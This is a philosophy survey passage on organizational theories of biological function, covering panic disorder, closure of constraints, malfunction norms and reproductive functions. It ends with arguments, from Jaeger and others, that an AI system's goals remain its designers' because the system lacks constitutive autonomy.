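Selected-effects theorists can reject the demand in both senses, but then an organism may fall short of its norm without being worse off. A strong appetite for sugar presumably helped our ancestors when food was scarce. Someone with a weak appetite for it may fall short of what selection favoured and be healthier as a result.

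## Does the account pick out the right systems and the right failures?

Organizational accounts tie a part's function to what keeps the organism going now, so they don't treat a weak appetite for sugar as a failure in someone who is healthier for it. Critics think these accounts get other cases wrong. Many things keep themselves going without having functions. The accounts also imply that a part that has stopped contributing has lost its function, not that it is failing to perform it. And some organs have functions even though they never help maintain the body.

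### Panic attacks and leaking hoses

Garson (2017) argues in *Against Organizational Functions* that organizational accounts give functions to far too many things. These accounts share the idea that a part can gain a function by contributing to a complex system and thereby to its own persistence. Without some further condition, Boorse's leaking gas hose fits this idea, because the leak persists by knocking out anyone who comes to mend it. Obesity also fits, because it can make a person less active, which helps to keep the person obese, but obesity doesn't have the function of making people inactive.

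Gerhard Schlosser, who worked out an early organizational account in 1998, tried to exclude such cases by requiring complexity. A state has a function only if the system can reproduce that state in different ways in different circumstances. Garson illustrates this with the mimic octopus, which can pass for a flatfish, a lionfish or a sea snake depending on the situation. The hose does not meet the requirement because it can only leak gas.

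Garson's main counterexample is panic disorder, a tendency to have repeated attacks of intense fear. According to a theory that the psychologist David Clark proposed in the 1980s, an attack begins when someone misreads a harmless sensation. For example, a person feels light-headed in a yoga posture, takes this for the start of a heart attack, becomes frightened and notices more sensations. After one attack, the person watches their body more closely, which makes another misreading more likely. They may also give up yoga, and so never find out that the posture was harmless.

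The disorder therefore keeps itself going in more than one way, as Schlosser's condition requires. It also seems to meet C3, the condition that different structures contribute in different ways, because the watchfulness, the false beliefs and the attacks each play a different part. Yet doctors regard panic attacks as a disorder, and they wouldn't say that an attack has the function of making people watch their heartbeat.

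McLaughlin adds a different condition, that a part's activity must benefit the system. Nothing is good or bad for a hose, so the leak has no function. Garson objects that a naturalistic theory should use only value-neutral terms, and that McLaughlin never gives an extensive analysis of what it is for a system to have a good. But Saborido, Mossio and Moreno (2011), in *Biological organization and cross-generation functions*, quote a passage in which McLaughlin equates what is good for an organism with what is good for its characteristic activity, which he identifies as reproducing itself. This analysis contains no unexplained value, but the counterexample applies again, since a panic disorder also reproduces itself.

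A better reply is that a panic disorder isn't a closed system. Rider (2024), in *Closure of Constraints as a Theoretical Model*, explains this with an example from Mossio and Moreno. Balls on a frictionless billiard table could keep colliding forever, but their collisions don't make or repair any balls, so this is a cycle without closure. Similarly, panic attacks make further attacks likely, but the rest of the body builds and maintains the nerves, glands and blood vessels that take part in them.

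Rider also relies on Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints counts as closed. Because a panic disorder belongs to a person, its parts have functions only if they help to maintain that person, and panic attacks generally don't.

Garson anticipates something like this. He thinks that limiting functions to whatever maintains an organism would defeat the purpose of a general theory, especially since Saborido and colleagues allow that parts of an ecosystem might have functions too. But the rule is to look for the largest closed system, whether or not that is an organism, so it deals with panic disorder without a special exception.

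The rule does cause trouble if ecosystems are closed. A rabbit would then belong to a larger closed set and no longer count as closed itself, so its heart would have a function only through the rabbit's contribution to the ecosystem. Montévil and Mossio could avoid this by saying that ecosystems only tend towards closure. Some researchers who have extended the theory to ecology say that functions need only such a tendency, but then a panic disorder might qualify too.

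Rider's main defence is to treat closure as a general model instead of a definition. He thinks that adding conditions to exclude counterexamples will only invite new ones. He follows the biologist Richard Levins, who argued in 1966 that a model can't be fully general, realistic and precise at once. A model that covers everything from bacteria to whales has to leave out a lot of detail, so it may also fit a few things it wasn't meant to cover. On this view, we should judge closure by how well it guides research.

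One of Rider's examples comes from Montévil and the cancer researcher Ana Soto, who study how breast cells organize themselves in a three-dimensional culture. The cells constrain one another directly and also rearrange the fibres around them, which then constrain other cells. The researchers can find out what each constraint contributes by adding or removing constraints.

Rider concedes a good deal in this defence. He says he doesn't intend a robust defence against the charge that the theory lets in too much, and he accepts that the theory might be open to such objections if we read it as a definition. He also has to reinterpret Montévil and Mossio, who wrote that they were not providing a model.

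The concession is harmless for a biologist who wants to understand breast tissue, but it is a problem for anyone who wants to use closure to separate intrinsic norms from derived ones. If closure is only a useful simplification, the fact that it fits a system doesn't show that the system has norms of its own, just as the usefulness of treating a planet as a single point doesn't show that planets have no size.

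### Cities, species and ecosystems

Christensen and Bickhard don't regard breadth as a fault. They count cities, species, reproductive lineages and some biological communities as autonomous systems. On this view, a sewer would serve a function in a city much as a kidney does in a body. This is not absurd, because a city needs constant supplies and repairs and would decay without what its parts do.

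But a city can also persist while harming its residents. Suppose a town's only factory poisons the river, but its wages keep people from moving away. The factory helps to maintain the town, so on Christensen and Bickhard's account it serves a function there, even if everyone would be better off living somewhere else. We can accept this if serving a function only means contributing to something's persistence. We would find it much harder to accept that the town has a good of its own, which the factory promotes while making people ill. The same problem would arise for companies, including those that run AI models.

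Species raise another doubt. The philosopher Craig Delancey pointed out in 2006 that a species has no clear boundary or stable form, and that it's hard to see how its organization makes it a single thing, as a cell's does. Saborido and colleagues find ecosystems more promising, because their organisms depend on one another and the loss of one kind may lead to the loss of the rest. But they admit that ecosystems have no physical boundaries either.

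Montévil and Mossio's requirement of direct dependence would probably exclude most cities, for the same reason it excludes their group of hunters and cooks. An engineer who repairs a power station depends on its electricity mainly through a long series of shops, farms and kitchens. However, Montévil and Mossio admit they have no theoretical justification for this requirement.

Defenders of the account would do the most to settle the liberality objection by showing why direct dependence matters without relying on the cases they want to exclude. Biologists could then trace which constraints depend on which in a body, a panic disorder and a city, and both sides would have a reason to accept the result even if it surprised them.

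Intuitions about examples are unlikely to settle the question, because the two sides don't share them. Garson is willing to say that parts of a tumour have functions, since they help the tumour persist and grow. Saborido and colleagues say their account has the advantage of giving cancerous traits no function.

### A failing heart

A woman's coronary arteries, which supply blood to the heart muscle, have become stiff and narrow. At first she feels well at rest but gets chest pain when she climbs stairs. Later, the muscle gets too little blood even when she is sitting down, and one day her heart stops. Her doctors would say that it had been failing for years. But a stopped heart contributes nothing to maintaining the body, so it doesn't meet C1, which was a condition for having a function at all.

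In 2009, Mossio and colleagues avoided this problem by defining functions for types of parts. Every human regime of self-maintenance requires hearts to pump, so pumping is still the function of this woman's heart.

This works only if something other than pumping makes the organ a heart, and some critics expect that to be the organ's history. Mossio and colleagues could instead appeal to C2 and say that her body built the organ by the same processes that build hearts in other people. That answer doesn't mention natural selection, but it compares her with other people, so the standard for her heart wouldn't come from her own organization alone.

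The 2009 definition explains less about the years before her heart stopped. Her heart was still helping to keep her alive, so it met C1, and the three conditions don't distinguish a heart that does this well from one that does it badly. Moreno and Mossio later wrote that a part either has a function or doesn't, while malfunction comes in degrees. They therefore needed something besides the three conditions to account for the degrees.

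Their solution, developed with Saborido, uses two orders of norms. First-order norms come from the way the parts depend on one another, since each has to work within the range the others need. Second-order norms come from regulation, which shifts the organism from one regime to another. A part malfunctions when it meets the first-order norms but not the second-order ones.

Moreno and Mossio use the example of coronary arteries. Suppose a woman's heart muscle needs 250 millilitres of blood a minute at rest and 1,000 when she runs, but her arteries can deliver only 400. When a dog chases her, her nervous system speeds up her heart to prepare her body for running. Her arteries ought to widen enough to supply the extra blood, but they can't. They are malfunctioning, although they supplied enough blood while she was resting.

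Barandiaran states the general rule in terms of ranges. Suppose a part works within one range in regime A, and a regulator shifts the body to regime B, which requires the part to work within a different range. The part malfunctions if and only if it fails to reach the new range. This explains why doctors put patients on a treadmill to look for problems that don't show up at rest.

But Barandiaran argues that the rule leaves out many ordinary failures. If the woman's arteries become so narrow that they supply too little blood even at rest, the rule doesn't count them as malfunctioning, because no regulator has called for a change of regime. A regulator can malfunction only if another regulator controls it, and the series has to end somewhere. If the woman's nervous system didn't speed up her heart in response to the dog, the rule might not identify any malfunction.

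It also leaves out the stopped heart. Moreno and Mossio describe malfunctions as a subset of functions that meet first-order norms. A stopped heart doesn't meet those norms, so it would be non-functional rather than malfunctioning, and they would have to return to the 2009 answer to explain why it still ought to pump.

Barandiaran blames these gaps partly on the assumption that regulation works like a switch. Some regulation does, such as a bacterium's change from one sugar to another. But a heart speeds up and slows down by small amounts all day, and people are rarely completely at rest or under full stress.

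His alternative extends the normative field that he and Egbert developed for their simulated cell. To find the norm for the heart, we hold its pumping fixed and work out what would happen to the rest of the body. If the woman would eventually die, her heart ought to increase its pumping by at least the smallest steady amount that would prevent her death.

We can then do the same for each of the other parts. Regulators have norms in the same way as everything else, so Barandiaran doesn't need separate orders of norms. He also distinguishes three kinds of dysfunction:

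- **Subfunction:** the part does the right sort of thing, but too slowly or too little.
- **Malfunction:** the part's activity goes against what the body needs or bears no relation to it. This is narrower than the usual meaning of the word.
- **Nonfunction:** the part does nothing useful when the body needs it to act.

The two approaches describe the woman's possible problems differently:

| What goes wrong | Two orders of norms | Barandiaran |
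|---|---|---|
| Her arteries supply enough blood at rest but too little when she runs | Malfunction | Subfunction |
| They supply too little even at rest | No malfunction | Subfunction |
| Her heart slows down when her nervous system signals it to speed up | Malfunction | Malfunction |
| Her nervous system never sends the signal | No malfunction, unless something else regulates it | Nonfunction |
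| Her heart stops | Non-functional, so no malfunction | Nonfunction |

Barandiaran's approach uses one kind of norm to cover more of what doctors call failure, but it doesn't immediately identify which part has failed. If the heart muscle gets too little oxygen, the arteries may be too narrow or the blood may contain too few red cells. Christensen suggested in 2012 that dysfunction belongs to the whole network and not to the heart alone, because an artificial heart removes it.

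To identify which part is responsible for a failure, Barandiaran proposes varying each part in turn, within the range it could realistically reach, to see whether that change alone would meet the body's need. If no such change is possible, he looks at whatever is restricting the part. In his example, something blocks the channels through which a cell takes in food, and the enzyme that should have removed the blockage is missing. The missing enzyme is therefore responsible for the failure in the channels.

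The difficulty is deciding what a part could realistically do. The woman's stiff arteries can't widen any further. Saying that healthy arteries would widen more brings back the comparison with other people. And if nothing in her body could have kept the arteries flexible, looking further back won't reveal another part that failed.

Barandiaran can answer that we can tell what the body needs from a part by looking at the rest of the body. When one kidney is damaged, the other grows and filters more blood, which may keep the blood clean for years. But the extra work eventually scars the healthy kidney. Barandiaran concludes that the body is organized for two working kidneys, and that the damaged one is dysfunctional even while the other makes up for it.

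The answer works only if compensating for a failed part leaves the body worse off in some way. Suppose engineers gave the woman an artificial pump that worked so well that her body was no worse off. The stopping of her own heart would then harm no other part of her body, so it's hard to see how the heart would still be failing on this account, or on Christensen and Bickhard's.

A heart with a defect from birth would be a good test, because the body around it has never had a better heart. If physiologists could work out from that body alone how much blood its heart ought to pump, organizational theorists could explain malfunction without referring to ancestors or other people. Working this out may not be possible, because blood vessels partly grow to suit the flow through them, and a body that has always had a weak heart may show little sign of needing a stronger one. If physiologists had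 to look at other people's hearts, the account would need types after all.

### Organs that serve the next generation

Barandiaran's norms also apply only where a body is at risk. A man whose sperm can't swim is in no danger from this, yet most biologists would say something is wrong with his sperm.

The problem comes from C1 and C2. A father's body makes his semen, as C2 requires, but the semen doesn't help maintain his body. It helps bring a child into existence, but the child's body didn't make it, so neither body meets both conditions. Garson gives bee stings as another example, since a sting has a function but doesn't help preserve itself.

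Schlosser and McLaughlin avoid the problem by considering types of part. A heart's pumping helps ensure there will be a heart later, and fertilization helps ensure there will be semen later. Their account treats these cases alike, even though the later heart is the same one and the later semen is in another animal.

Delancey thinks this difference is too important to ignore, so he divides the concept of function in two. In both cases, a structure s at one time is needed to produce an effect F, and F is needed for there to be a structure of the same kind afterwards:

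- **Self-sustaining function:** F helps to sustain s itself, within a single complex system such as an organism.
- **Self-reproducing function:** F helps to establish a different structure of the same kind, either in the same system or in another system of the same type.

Delancey defines self-sustaining functions, such as the heart's pumping, separately from self-reproducing functions, such as semen's role in fertilization. He would prefer a single definition if one worked, but he thinks two definitions are simpler than a theory that has to treat a whole species as an autonomous system, as Christensen and Bickhard do to include semen.

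Saborido and colleagues try to keep a single definition without relying on species. They begin with how one organism changes over time. A woman of 50 differs from the girl she was at five in size, shape and most of her matter. We still regard the two as stages of one self-maintaining system, because the earlier stage passed its organization to the later one through an unbroken material connection. If we counted each stage as a separate system, no part would ever maintain the system that made it, and hearts would have no function either.

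Saborido and colleagues then argue that a parent and child are connected in the same way. A child develops from cells that were once parts of its parents' bodies, a relation the philosopher James Griesemer calls material overlap. They conclude that parent and child belong to one organization that lasts longer than either of them. That organization makes semen and is maintained by it, so semen meets both conditions.

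On this view, organs differ only in how long the circle of self-maintenance takes to complete. Someone who stops breathing is soon in danger, someone who stops eating can last for days, and for semen the circle takes a generation.

Saborido and colleagues also appeal to the chemistry of very simple cells. A cell that replaces its components faster than they decay will grow and divide, and one that replaces them too slowly will fall apart. A cell would do neither only if the two rates happened to match. Reproduction would therefore have been the usual way for early cells to maintain their organization, rather than something they did in addition to maintaining it.

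The argument shows that we can look for self-maintenance over periods other than one animal's lifetime. But parent and child differ from two stages of one person, because they can be alive at the same time and either can die without the other. If they form a single organization, a parent's death need not end it. A man's infertility might end that organization, but it wouldn't end his life. So the norm that his sperm fail to meet is less clearly his own than the norm that his heart would fail to meet if it stopped.

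Worker honeybees are an even harder case. A worker rarely has offspring, so the material connection that Saborido and colleagues describe doesn't usually pass through her to the next generation. Her sting protects the colony, but using it against a mammal normally kills her. To give the sting a function, Saborido and colleagues would probably have to treat the colony as the self-maintaining system, although they hoped to explain reproductive functions without such a larger system. Delancey's definition covers the sting more easily, because it requires only that stings help to bring about other stings.

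### Whether the reply brings history back

Artiga and Martínez (2016), in *The Organizational Account of Function is an Etiological Account of Function*, argue that the reply about parents and children turns the organizational account into a historical one. Their example is a donkey's semen. Donkey semen has helped to maintain a lineage of donkeys, which satisfies C1, and the lineage produces this donkey's semen, which satisfies C2. It follows that this donkey's semen exists because semen helped its ancestors to reproduce.

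It is hard for the account to avoid appealing to the past. Consider a donkey that never mates. Its semen has a function, even if it is defective, but will never maintain anything. The contribution that C1 requires must then have come from the semen of other donkeys, and the obvious candidates are the donkey's ancestors.

If Artiga and Martínez are right, the organizational account loses its main advantage over selected-effects accounts for this group of traits. The two accounts would still differ, because semen could have helped a lineage continue without ever competing against an alternative. The argument doesn't affect the heart's function, because the heart has been maintaining its own body.

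Mossio and Saborido (2016) reply in *Functions, Organization and Etiology* that the relevant system isn't the lineage. They say closure describes a network of parts that depend on one another, without reference to time, much as a wiring diagram shows which components depend on which but not when they were installed. Giving semen a function means finding its place in such a network, whatever produced it.

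This is hard to reconcile with the 2011 paper, in which Saborido and colleagues describe a parent and its offspring as "a minimal lineage with two elements" and say that a self-maintaining organization "can be observed only in time". If Mossio and Saborido now leave time out, their network can link semen to offspring and offspring to semen only as types of thing. That brings them close to Schlosser's account, which the 2011 paper was meant to improve on. If they include time, they still have to say whose semen contributed in the case of the donkey that never mates.

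We can test the charge with Davidson's accidental double. Suppose the molecules form a copy of a man whose sperm can't swim. The double has no ancestors, and its body works just as well without the sperm. If Mossio and Saborido can explain what is wrong with the sperm by describing only the double's present organization, Artiga and Martínez are mistaken. If not, Mossio and Saborido can either say that nothing is wrong with the sperm, as Millikan would, or compare the double with men who do have ancestors. Either answer would favour something like Delancey's division, in which present organization explains the functions of hearts, and history or membership of a type explains those of sperm.

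## Does needing something to survive create a standard of success?

The organizational account is strongest for the heart, but even there it requires a further argument to get from what the body needs to what the heart ought to do. We can predict that a woman will die if her heart stops, but that prediction alone doesn't establish a standard that her heart ought to meet.

Mossio and colleagues stated the argument most explicitly in 2009. It has five steps:

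1. In a self-maintaining system, the system's activity helps to supply the conditions that this activity needs.
2. So the system exists only as long as it acts in certain ways.
3. What it does is therefore relevant to the system itself.
4. This gives a criterion for what the system is supposed to do, because it "must" act in those ways or cease to exist.
5. The conditions of the system's existence are therefore the norms of its activity.

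The first two steps concern physics and biology. The problem is that "relevant" and "must" each have two meanings. Oxygen is relevant to a house fire because it affects whether the fire burns, while the fire is relevant to the owner because she cares about her house. Similarly, an ice cube must stay below freezing or it will melt, and a driver must stop at a red light, but only the driver can break a rule. Steps 1 and 2 establish only the first meaning of each word, and step 5 needs a standard that a system can fail to meet.

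A hurricane needs heat to survive, but that need doesn't create a standard of success. The hurricane draws energy from warm sea water, and its winds speed up the evaporation that feeds it, so it helps to maintain itself. It must keep its supply of heat to continue, but it must equally lose that supply to die out. Neither requirement establishes which outcome would be a failure, and forecasters don't conclude that a hurricane has gone wrong when it crosses the coast and fades.

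Critics point out that rain depends on the sun warming the sea, yet it doesn't follow that the sun ought to warm it. In an organism the dependence runs both ways, since the heart needs the lungs and the lungs need the heart. But if one-way dependence creates no standard of success, it isn't clear why mutual dependence should. It still might, because a whole can have properties that its parts lack, but defenders need to explain what mutual dependence adds.

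Mossio and colleagues make the problem worse by holding that oxygen is subject to the same kind of normativity as the heart, because it also helps keep the body going. Yet if a climber on Everest gets too little oxygen, the thin air hasn't failed at anything. The climber needs oxygen as badly as she needs her heart, so need alone can't make a stopped heart a failure.

Mossio and colleagues also have to refine the argument to cover parts that people can live without, such as eyes. When someone goes blind, only the organization that relied on sight ends. But an organization can end without anything going wrong, as a caterpillar's does when it becomes a butterfly. To count blindness as a failure and metamorphosis as normal development, we need a reason to favour some organizations over others, and the fact that one has ended doesn't provide it.

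### What defenders can say

Christensen and Bickhard anticipate part of this objection. On the view they oppose, a system always has some pattern, and if the pattern changes, there is no reason to prefer the old one to the new. Their answer relies on the physical fact that it takes work for a cell to last but not for it to decay.

Survival is a natural reference point for a cell because the cell's activity contributes to it. But that doesn't explain why not surviving is a failure. A hurricane also has to keep drawing heat from the sea to last, so anyone who finds it odd to call a fading hurricane a failure needs another reason to call a dying cell one.

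Christensen and Bickhard give a better answer to the separate charge of circularity. The cyberneticists of the 1940s explained goal-directed behaviour by feedback, but they identified feedback mechanisms by the goals these mechanisms served. Explaining functions as contributions to health has a similar flaw, because "health" already implies that things are going as they should. Christensen and Bickhard's account might be circular in the same way. It explains norms by what contributes to autonomy, and autonomy by the way a system generates itself, but self-generation may sound like another word for success.

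They reply that the two physical conditions for autonomy, cohesion and work, can occur separately. A rock holds together without doing work to stay that way. A landslide does work when it knocks down trees, but that work doesn't hold the landslide together. A physicist could check for either condition without knowing what would count as success, so the definition isn't circular.

However, they then say that cohesion provides the perspective from which to evaluate the work. The physicist who has measured both would still have to decide to judge the work by the cohesion. Removing every evaluative term from the definition removes the circularity but makes it harder to see where the evaluation comes from.

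Mossio and Bich (2014), in *What makes biological organisation teleological?*, try to supply the missing step with the idea of self-determination. In their sense, a system determines itself when its activity helps to set the conditions under which its own loop can run. A cell does this by making the enzymes and membrane without which its chemistry would stop. The water cycle doesn't. A river flows where it does because of the slope of the ground, which the cycle didn't make, and although the river deepens its bed, the water would keep circulating without that change. Mossio and Bich conclude that a cell's goal and its existence are the same thing, whereas somebody else chose the knife's goal of cutting.

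If there is a norm, self-determination gives a good account of whose it is. The cybernetic definition of a goal is the range within which a mechanism holds some variable. Self-determination adds a distinction that this definition lacks, between a range that an engineer chose and one that the system's own existence depends on.

Self-maintenance is a weaker explanation of why there is a norm at all. Maturana and Varela started from much the same picture of organisms and concluded that autopoietic systems have no goals. Mossio and Bich object that this conclusion obscures the difference between organisms and everything else. But Maturana and Varela could fully describe that difference by saying which parts produce which other parts, without calling any of it a goal.

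Mossio and Bich are also more cautious about simple cases than the 2009 paper, which treated the loop in a candle flame as enough for a norm. Five years later, they report that researchers disagree about whether such systems constrain themselves, and they leave the question to future work.

Defenders can instead make a weaker claim. Mossio and colleagues put quotation marks around "must" and "supposed" when they state their argument, which suggests that they didn't mean a full "ought". Barandiaran asks only that a theory let us judge a part to be malfunctioning by a standard that isn't arbitrary. The conditions of a system's existence can provide such a standard. Defenders can then define norms as conditions of existence, much as chemists define acids by their ability to donate protons, instead of deducing norms from facts. They can ask us to judge the definition by how well it sorts cases.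 Selected-effects theorists are in much the same position since, as Davies complains, the fact that hearts spread because they pumped doesn't entail that hearts ought to pump.

This modest version survives the objection, but it can't support everything defenders have claimed. "The bacterium is failing" now means that its activity has left the limits within which it can survive. Saying that the bacterium has a stake in what it does means that its activity affects whether it exists. It doesn't follow that existing is worth anything to the bacterium. The definition also has to handle cases where surviving and succeeding seem to differ.

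### When survival and success part

Female octopuses of many species stop eating while they guard their eggs, and they die around the time the eggs hatch. In 1977 the psychologist Jerome Wodinsky traced this to a pair of glands near the eyes. When he removed the glands from brooding females, they abandoned their eggs, started eating again and lived much longer, so it is hard to say whether the operation cured or damaged them.

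If the norm is each octopus's own survival, he had cured them. Mossio and colleagues accept this sort of result, and say explicitly that reproductive traits have no function for the individual that has them. They suggest that such traits have functions in "second-order" systems, made up of many organisms. Each organism lives for a limited time, but together they maintain a line of descent or an ecosystem, which in turn keeps producing organisms. They admit that nobody has worked out a theory of such systems.

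On this suggestion, two norms apply to the brooding octopus. She meets her lineage's norm by starving, but violates her own. The account is consistent, but it implies that a mother who raises her brood successfully has failed by the only standard that is hers. A selected-effects theorist would avoid the second norm by saying that the glands are doing what selection favoured, but that doesn't make starving any better for the octopus.

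A person who dies for a cause is a harder case, because there may be no offspring or line of descent to supply the other norm. Terence MacSwiney, the Lord Mayor of Cork, died in Brixton Prison in 1920 after refusing food for 74 days in protest at his imprisonment. He was failing by the norms of his metabolism throughout the fast, although eating would have meant failing by the standard he had set himself.

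That standard can't come from the maintenance of his body, since meeting it required him to let his body fail. Norms of habit don't help much either, because the web of habits that made up his way of life ended when he died. Christensen and Bickhard, who count cities as autonomous systems, might also count a political movement as one, and MacSwiney's death did win attention for Irish independence. But then the standard would belong to the movement, and this explanation wouldn't cover people who sometimes die just as deliberately for causes that end with their deaths.

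If any standard can be a person's own, MacSwiney's commitment to go without food was his, so a norm can belong to someone without being a condition of that person's existence. Defenders can still hold that only a self-maintaining being could come to have commitments like his. This may be true, but the argument from conditions of existence doesn't show it, because it explains why he needed food but not how he came to be committed to refusing it.

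Tumours are a difficult case for the idea that self-maintenance creates a standard of success, because they maintain themselves well while harming the patient. Their cells divide, repair themselves and prompt the body to grow blood vessels that feed them. Mossio and Bich say that both a multicellular organism and each of its cells realize closure, meaning that their parts depend on one another for their continued existence, and that every class of closed system has norms. A cancer cell that keeps dividing may therefore be meeting its own norms while helping to violate the patient's. The reverse happens in an embryo's hand, where cells between the fingers kill themselves, which lets the fingers separate.

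Montévil and Mossio's rule that only the largest set of mutually dependent constraints counts as closed may not prevent this. The rule would make the cancer cell part of the patient only if each depended on the other. The body and its liver cells do depend on each other, but a cancer cell depends on a body that would do better without it. The largest closed set that includes the cancer cell's parts may therefore be the cell itself, or the tumour if its cells maintain one another. Either would then be distinct from the patient, as a tapeworm is from its host.

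One cancer that fits this description exactly spreads between dogs, mainly when they mate, and its cells descend from a tumour in a dog that died thousands of years ago. It has outlived that dog by so long that it makes little sense to say the only norms here are the dog's, and if tapeworms have norms of their own, this cancer does too.

### From a norm to a good

Nobody thinks a vet should hesitate to treat the dog. If the cancer has a norm, that doesn't imply that anything is good for the cancer, and even if something is, others may have no reason to care.

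Biocentrists in environmental philosophy hold that every living thing, including trees and fungi, counts morally in its own right because it has interests. Their opponents, the sentientists, hold that only a being that can suffer or enjoy itself has interests, so "watering is good for the tree" is at most a figure of speech. Moosavi sets out the usual biocentrist argument in *The Function Argument for Ascribing Interests*. Living things have parts organized towards ends, such as roots that take up water. Whatever helps those parts do their work is good for the organism, and whatever hinders them is bad for it.

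The standard objection is that the argument also covers knives. A chef's knife has a curved blade for rocking and a sharp edge for slicing, and washing it by hand keeps it working well, but we don't normally think that the knife benefits. The philosopher Gary Varner tried to exclude knives because natural selection didn't produce them. This would also exclude an organism that biologists designed in a laboratory, however much it resembled a natural one. Moosavi reports the philosopher Sune Holm's further reply that natural selection can act on some lifeless things that nobody credits with interests. Clay crystals may be an example.

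In *Teleology and biocentrism*, Holm (2017) therefore considered whether biocentrists would do better with the organizational account. Its clear appeal for them is that it distinguishes a knife, which does nothing to keep itself in existence, from a designed bacterium, which does as much as a natural one. Holm had claimed in an earlier paper that the account also avoids conflicts between what a part is supposed to do and what is in the organism's interest.

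The philosopher John Basl holds that something is good for an organism if it promotes one of the organism's ends, and that its ends are whatever selection on individual organisms favoured in its ancestors. If selection favoured the octopus's glands because octopuses that starved beside their eggs left more young, then on Basl's view starving is in one respect good for the octopus. The organizational account has the advantage of implying that the glands simply harm her. But it loses this advantage if its defenders also give the glands a function in a second-order system, because the glands are then supposed to do something that kills her.

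Holm recognized that flames and hurricanes are a problem for the organizational version because they maintain themselves too. Biocentrists could reply that only differentiated systems have functions and interests depend on functions. But Mossio and colleagues introduced differentiation to explain why it makes sense to ask what each part contributes. It isn't obvious why having different kinds of parts should determine whether anything can be good for the whole.

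Basl, in *Nothing good will come from giving up on aetiological accounts of teleology*, answered Holm's earlier paper by defending the appeal to selection. He is willing to accept that artefacts have interests, which most of his critics regard as a reason to reject the approach. Moosavi thinks neither version can succeed, because both rely on reductionist accounts of function. She prefers a non-reductionist account but concedes that an argument based on it would have a more limited scope.

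Even for animals that clearly have interests, functional norms are a poor guide to welfare. A hen in a small cage may be safer from predators and some diseases than a hen in a field, and her heart, lungs and gut may work well, but she can still be miserable. If her welfare includes how she feels, meeting every condition of her survival doesn't ensure it, and the organizational account would need a further premise to connect survival to welfare.

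Whether anyone else should care about an organism's good is a further question. Moosavi says that having interests is at best a necessary condition for counting morally. A biocentrist might hold that the dog's cancer has interests that count a little but are easily outweighed by the dog's. A sentientist would say that only the dog has interests. The two could still agree completely about which of the cancer's activities keep it going.

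## The case that an AI system's goals remain its designers'

A dog's cancer keeps itself going even though nobody wants it to. AI systems, as people now run them, don't keep themselves going. People build, power and repair the machines that an AI system runs on, and decide what to train the system for. Several philosophers and AI researchers conclude that the system's goals come from those people, however well it pursues those goals.

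At its strongest, this position doesn't assume that AI systems are stupid, or that something people made can never have goals of its own. It has three steps:

1. A goal is a system's own only if something about the system itself makes missing the goal a failure.
2. In an organism, self-maintenance does this, because an organism that stops doing what keeps it going ceases to exist.
3. An AI system exists whether or not it reaches its goals, so missing them is a failure only by the standards of the people who set or use them.

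The first two steps come from the organizational account, with all its difficulties. The third is about machines.

### Self-manufacture and target functions

The biologist and philosopher Johannes Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, starts from the closure of constraints that Montévil and Mossio describe, in which a cell's parts maintain one another. He calls this self-manufacture. The membrane, for example, controls what passes through it and so maintains the chemical conditions that new proteins need in order to fold.

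Jaeger derives an organism's first goal, to go on existing, from this arrangement. Nobody gave the organism that goal, because continuing to exist is what a self-manufacturing system does. Its other goals follow from what it must do to survive in its environment, such as swimming towards nutrients and avoiding toxins.

An algorithm needs people to supply its target function, which defines the result it works towards. They must also supply its computational environment, which includes the hardware, the operating system and data in the right format. A language model's target may be as general as completing any text plausibly, but Jaeger points out that somebody still chose it.

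He also contrasts how computers and cells are built. Engineers keep software separate from hardware so that one machine can run many programs, and a chess program doesn't make the chip that runs it. A cell has no such separation between its DNA and the proteins that read it, because it makes those proteins by reading the DNA.

A cell must keep working to last, while an algorithm can be "stored, erased, and reloaded" any number of times without affecting its performance. Laboratories can also store bacteria in freezers for years, and the cells grow again after thawing. But a thawed bacterium must start rebuilding itself or it will die, while a chess program restored from a backup has nothing to rebuild.

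Some of Jaeger's other arguments rely too much on definitions. He defines a machine as a mechanism on which an outside agent has imposed a purpose, and says that language models by definition perform a task that somebody programmed. If these definitions were enough, no discovery about a machine could show that its goals were its own. His argument from self-manufacture is better because we can check whether a system makes and maintains itself. He accepts that software could simulate self-manufacture, but doubts that the simulation would be alive.

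### What Jaeger expected of machines

Jaeger also argues that algorithms will never match people in general intelligence. He lists seven abilities that general intelligence requires, and thinks algorithms can manage only reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning. In his view, they can't use common sense, set their own goals, handle ambiguous situations or find new ways of representing what they know. He explains that an algorithm exists in a "small world", where someone has already defined every problem, while an organism lives in a "large world", where it first has to work out what the problem is.

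These are claims about performance, so tests can refute them. Jaeger accepts that algorithms outdo people at many clearly defined tasks, such as chess, complicated planning and long mathematical proofs. A fair test would therefore give a machine problems whose aims nobody had stated, and see whether it could work out the aims. If it could, it would have done something close to what Jaeger thinks algorithms can't do, even if he could reply that the problems still belonged to a small world because whoever set them had fixed what counted as solving them.

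He counts setting one's own goals as part of general intelligence, so he infers that a system without goals of its own can't be generally intelligent. We can reject that inference and still accept his claim about agency, that the system has no goals of its own. On his view even a bacterium has its own goals, while a model that passed every test of intelligence might have none.

### Two kinds of autonomy

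Froese, Virgo and Izquierdo (2007) name this separation in *Autonomy*. They reviewed research on artificial life, a field that studies living things partly by building systems that resemble them, and found that researchers meant very different things by "autonomous".

- **Behavioural autonomy** is the ability to deal with an environment in a stable or flexible way. It covers robots that work without supervision, systems that pursue goals, and systems that cope with disturbances. A designer can decide what counts as the system and what it is for.
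- **Constitutive autonomy** belongs to a system whose own processes make it a distinct thing and keep it in existence.

An AI agent that writes software for a whole day without help has much more behavioural autonomy than a thermostat, but no more constitutive autonomy. Varela, Maturana and Uribe made this point in 1974 about machines whose continued existence as units doesn't depend on what they do.

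Froese and colleagues found that artificial agents had gained behavioural autonomy since the 1990s, but in most studies researchers still stipulated the limits of viability. Froese and colleagues describe an agent modelled this way as constitutively autonomous "by definition only". Barandiaran and Egbert later criticized this practice.

They leave open whether people could build a constitutively autonomous system, and they report that Varela thought it possible in principle. Researchers disagree about whether this autonomy comes in degrees. Varela held that a system either produces itself or doesn't, whereas Bickhard thinks systems can contribute more or less to their own persistence. The distinction therefore supports only the conclusion that better performance doesn't bring a machine any closer to having goals of its own.

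### Whose failure it is

In *Human Goals are Constitutive of Agency in Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, the philosopher Elena Popa sets constitutive autonomy aside and asks where an AI system's goals come from. Her main example is a program that monitors people's mental health and learns to recognize warning signs that its programmers never listed. When the signs are unclear, it overestimates the risk that the user will harm themselves.

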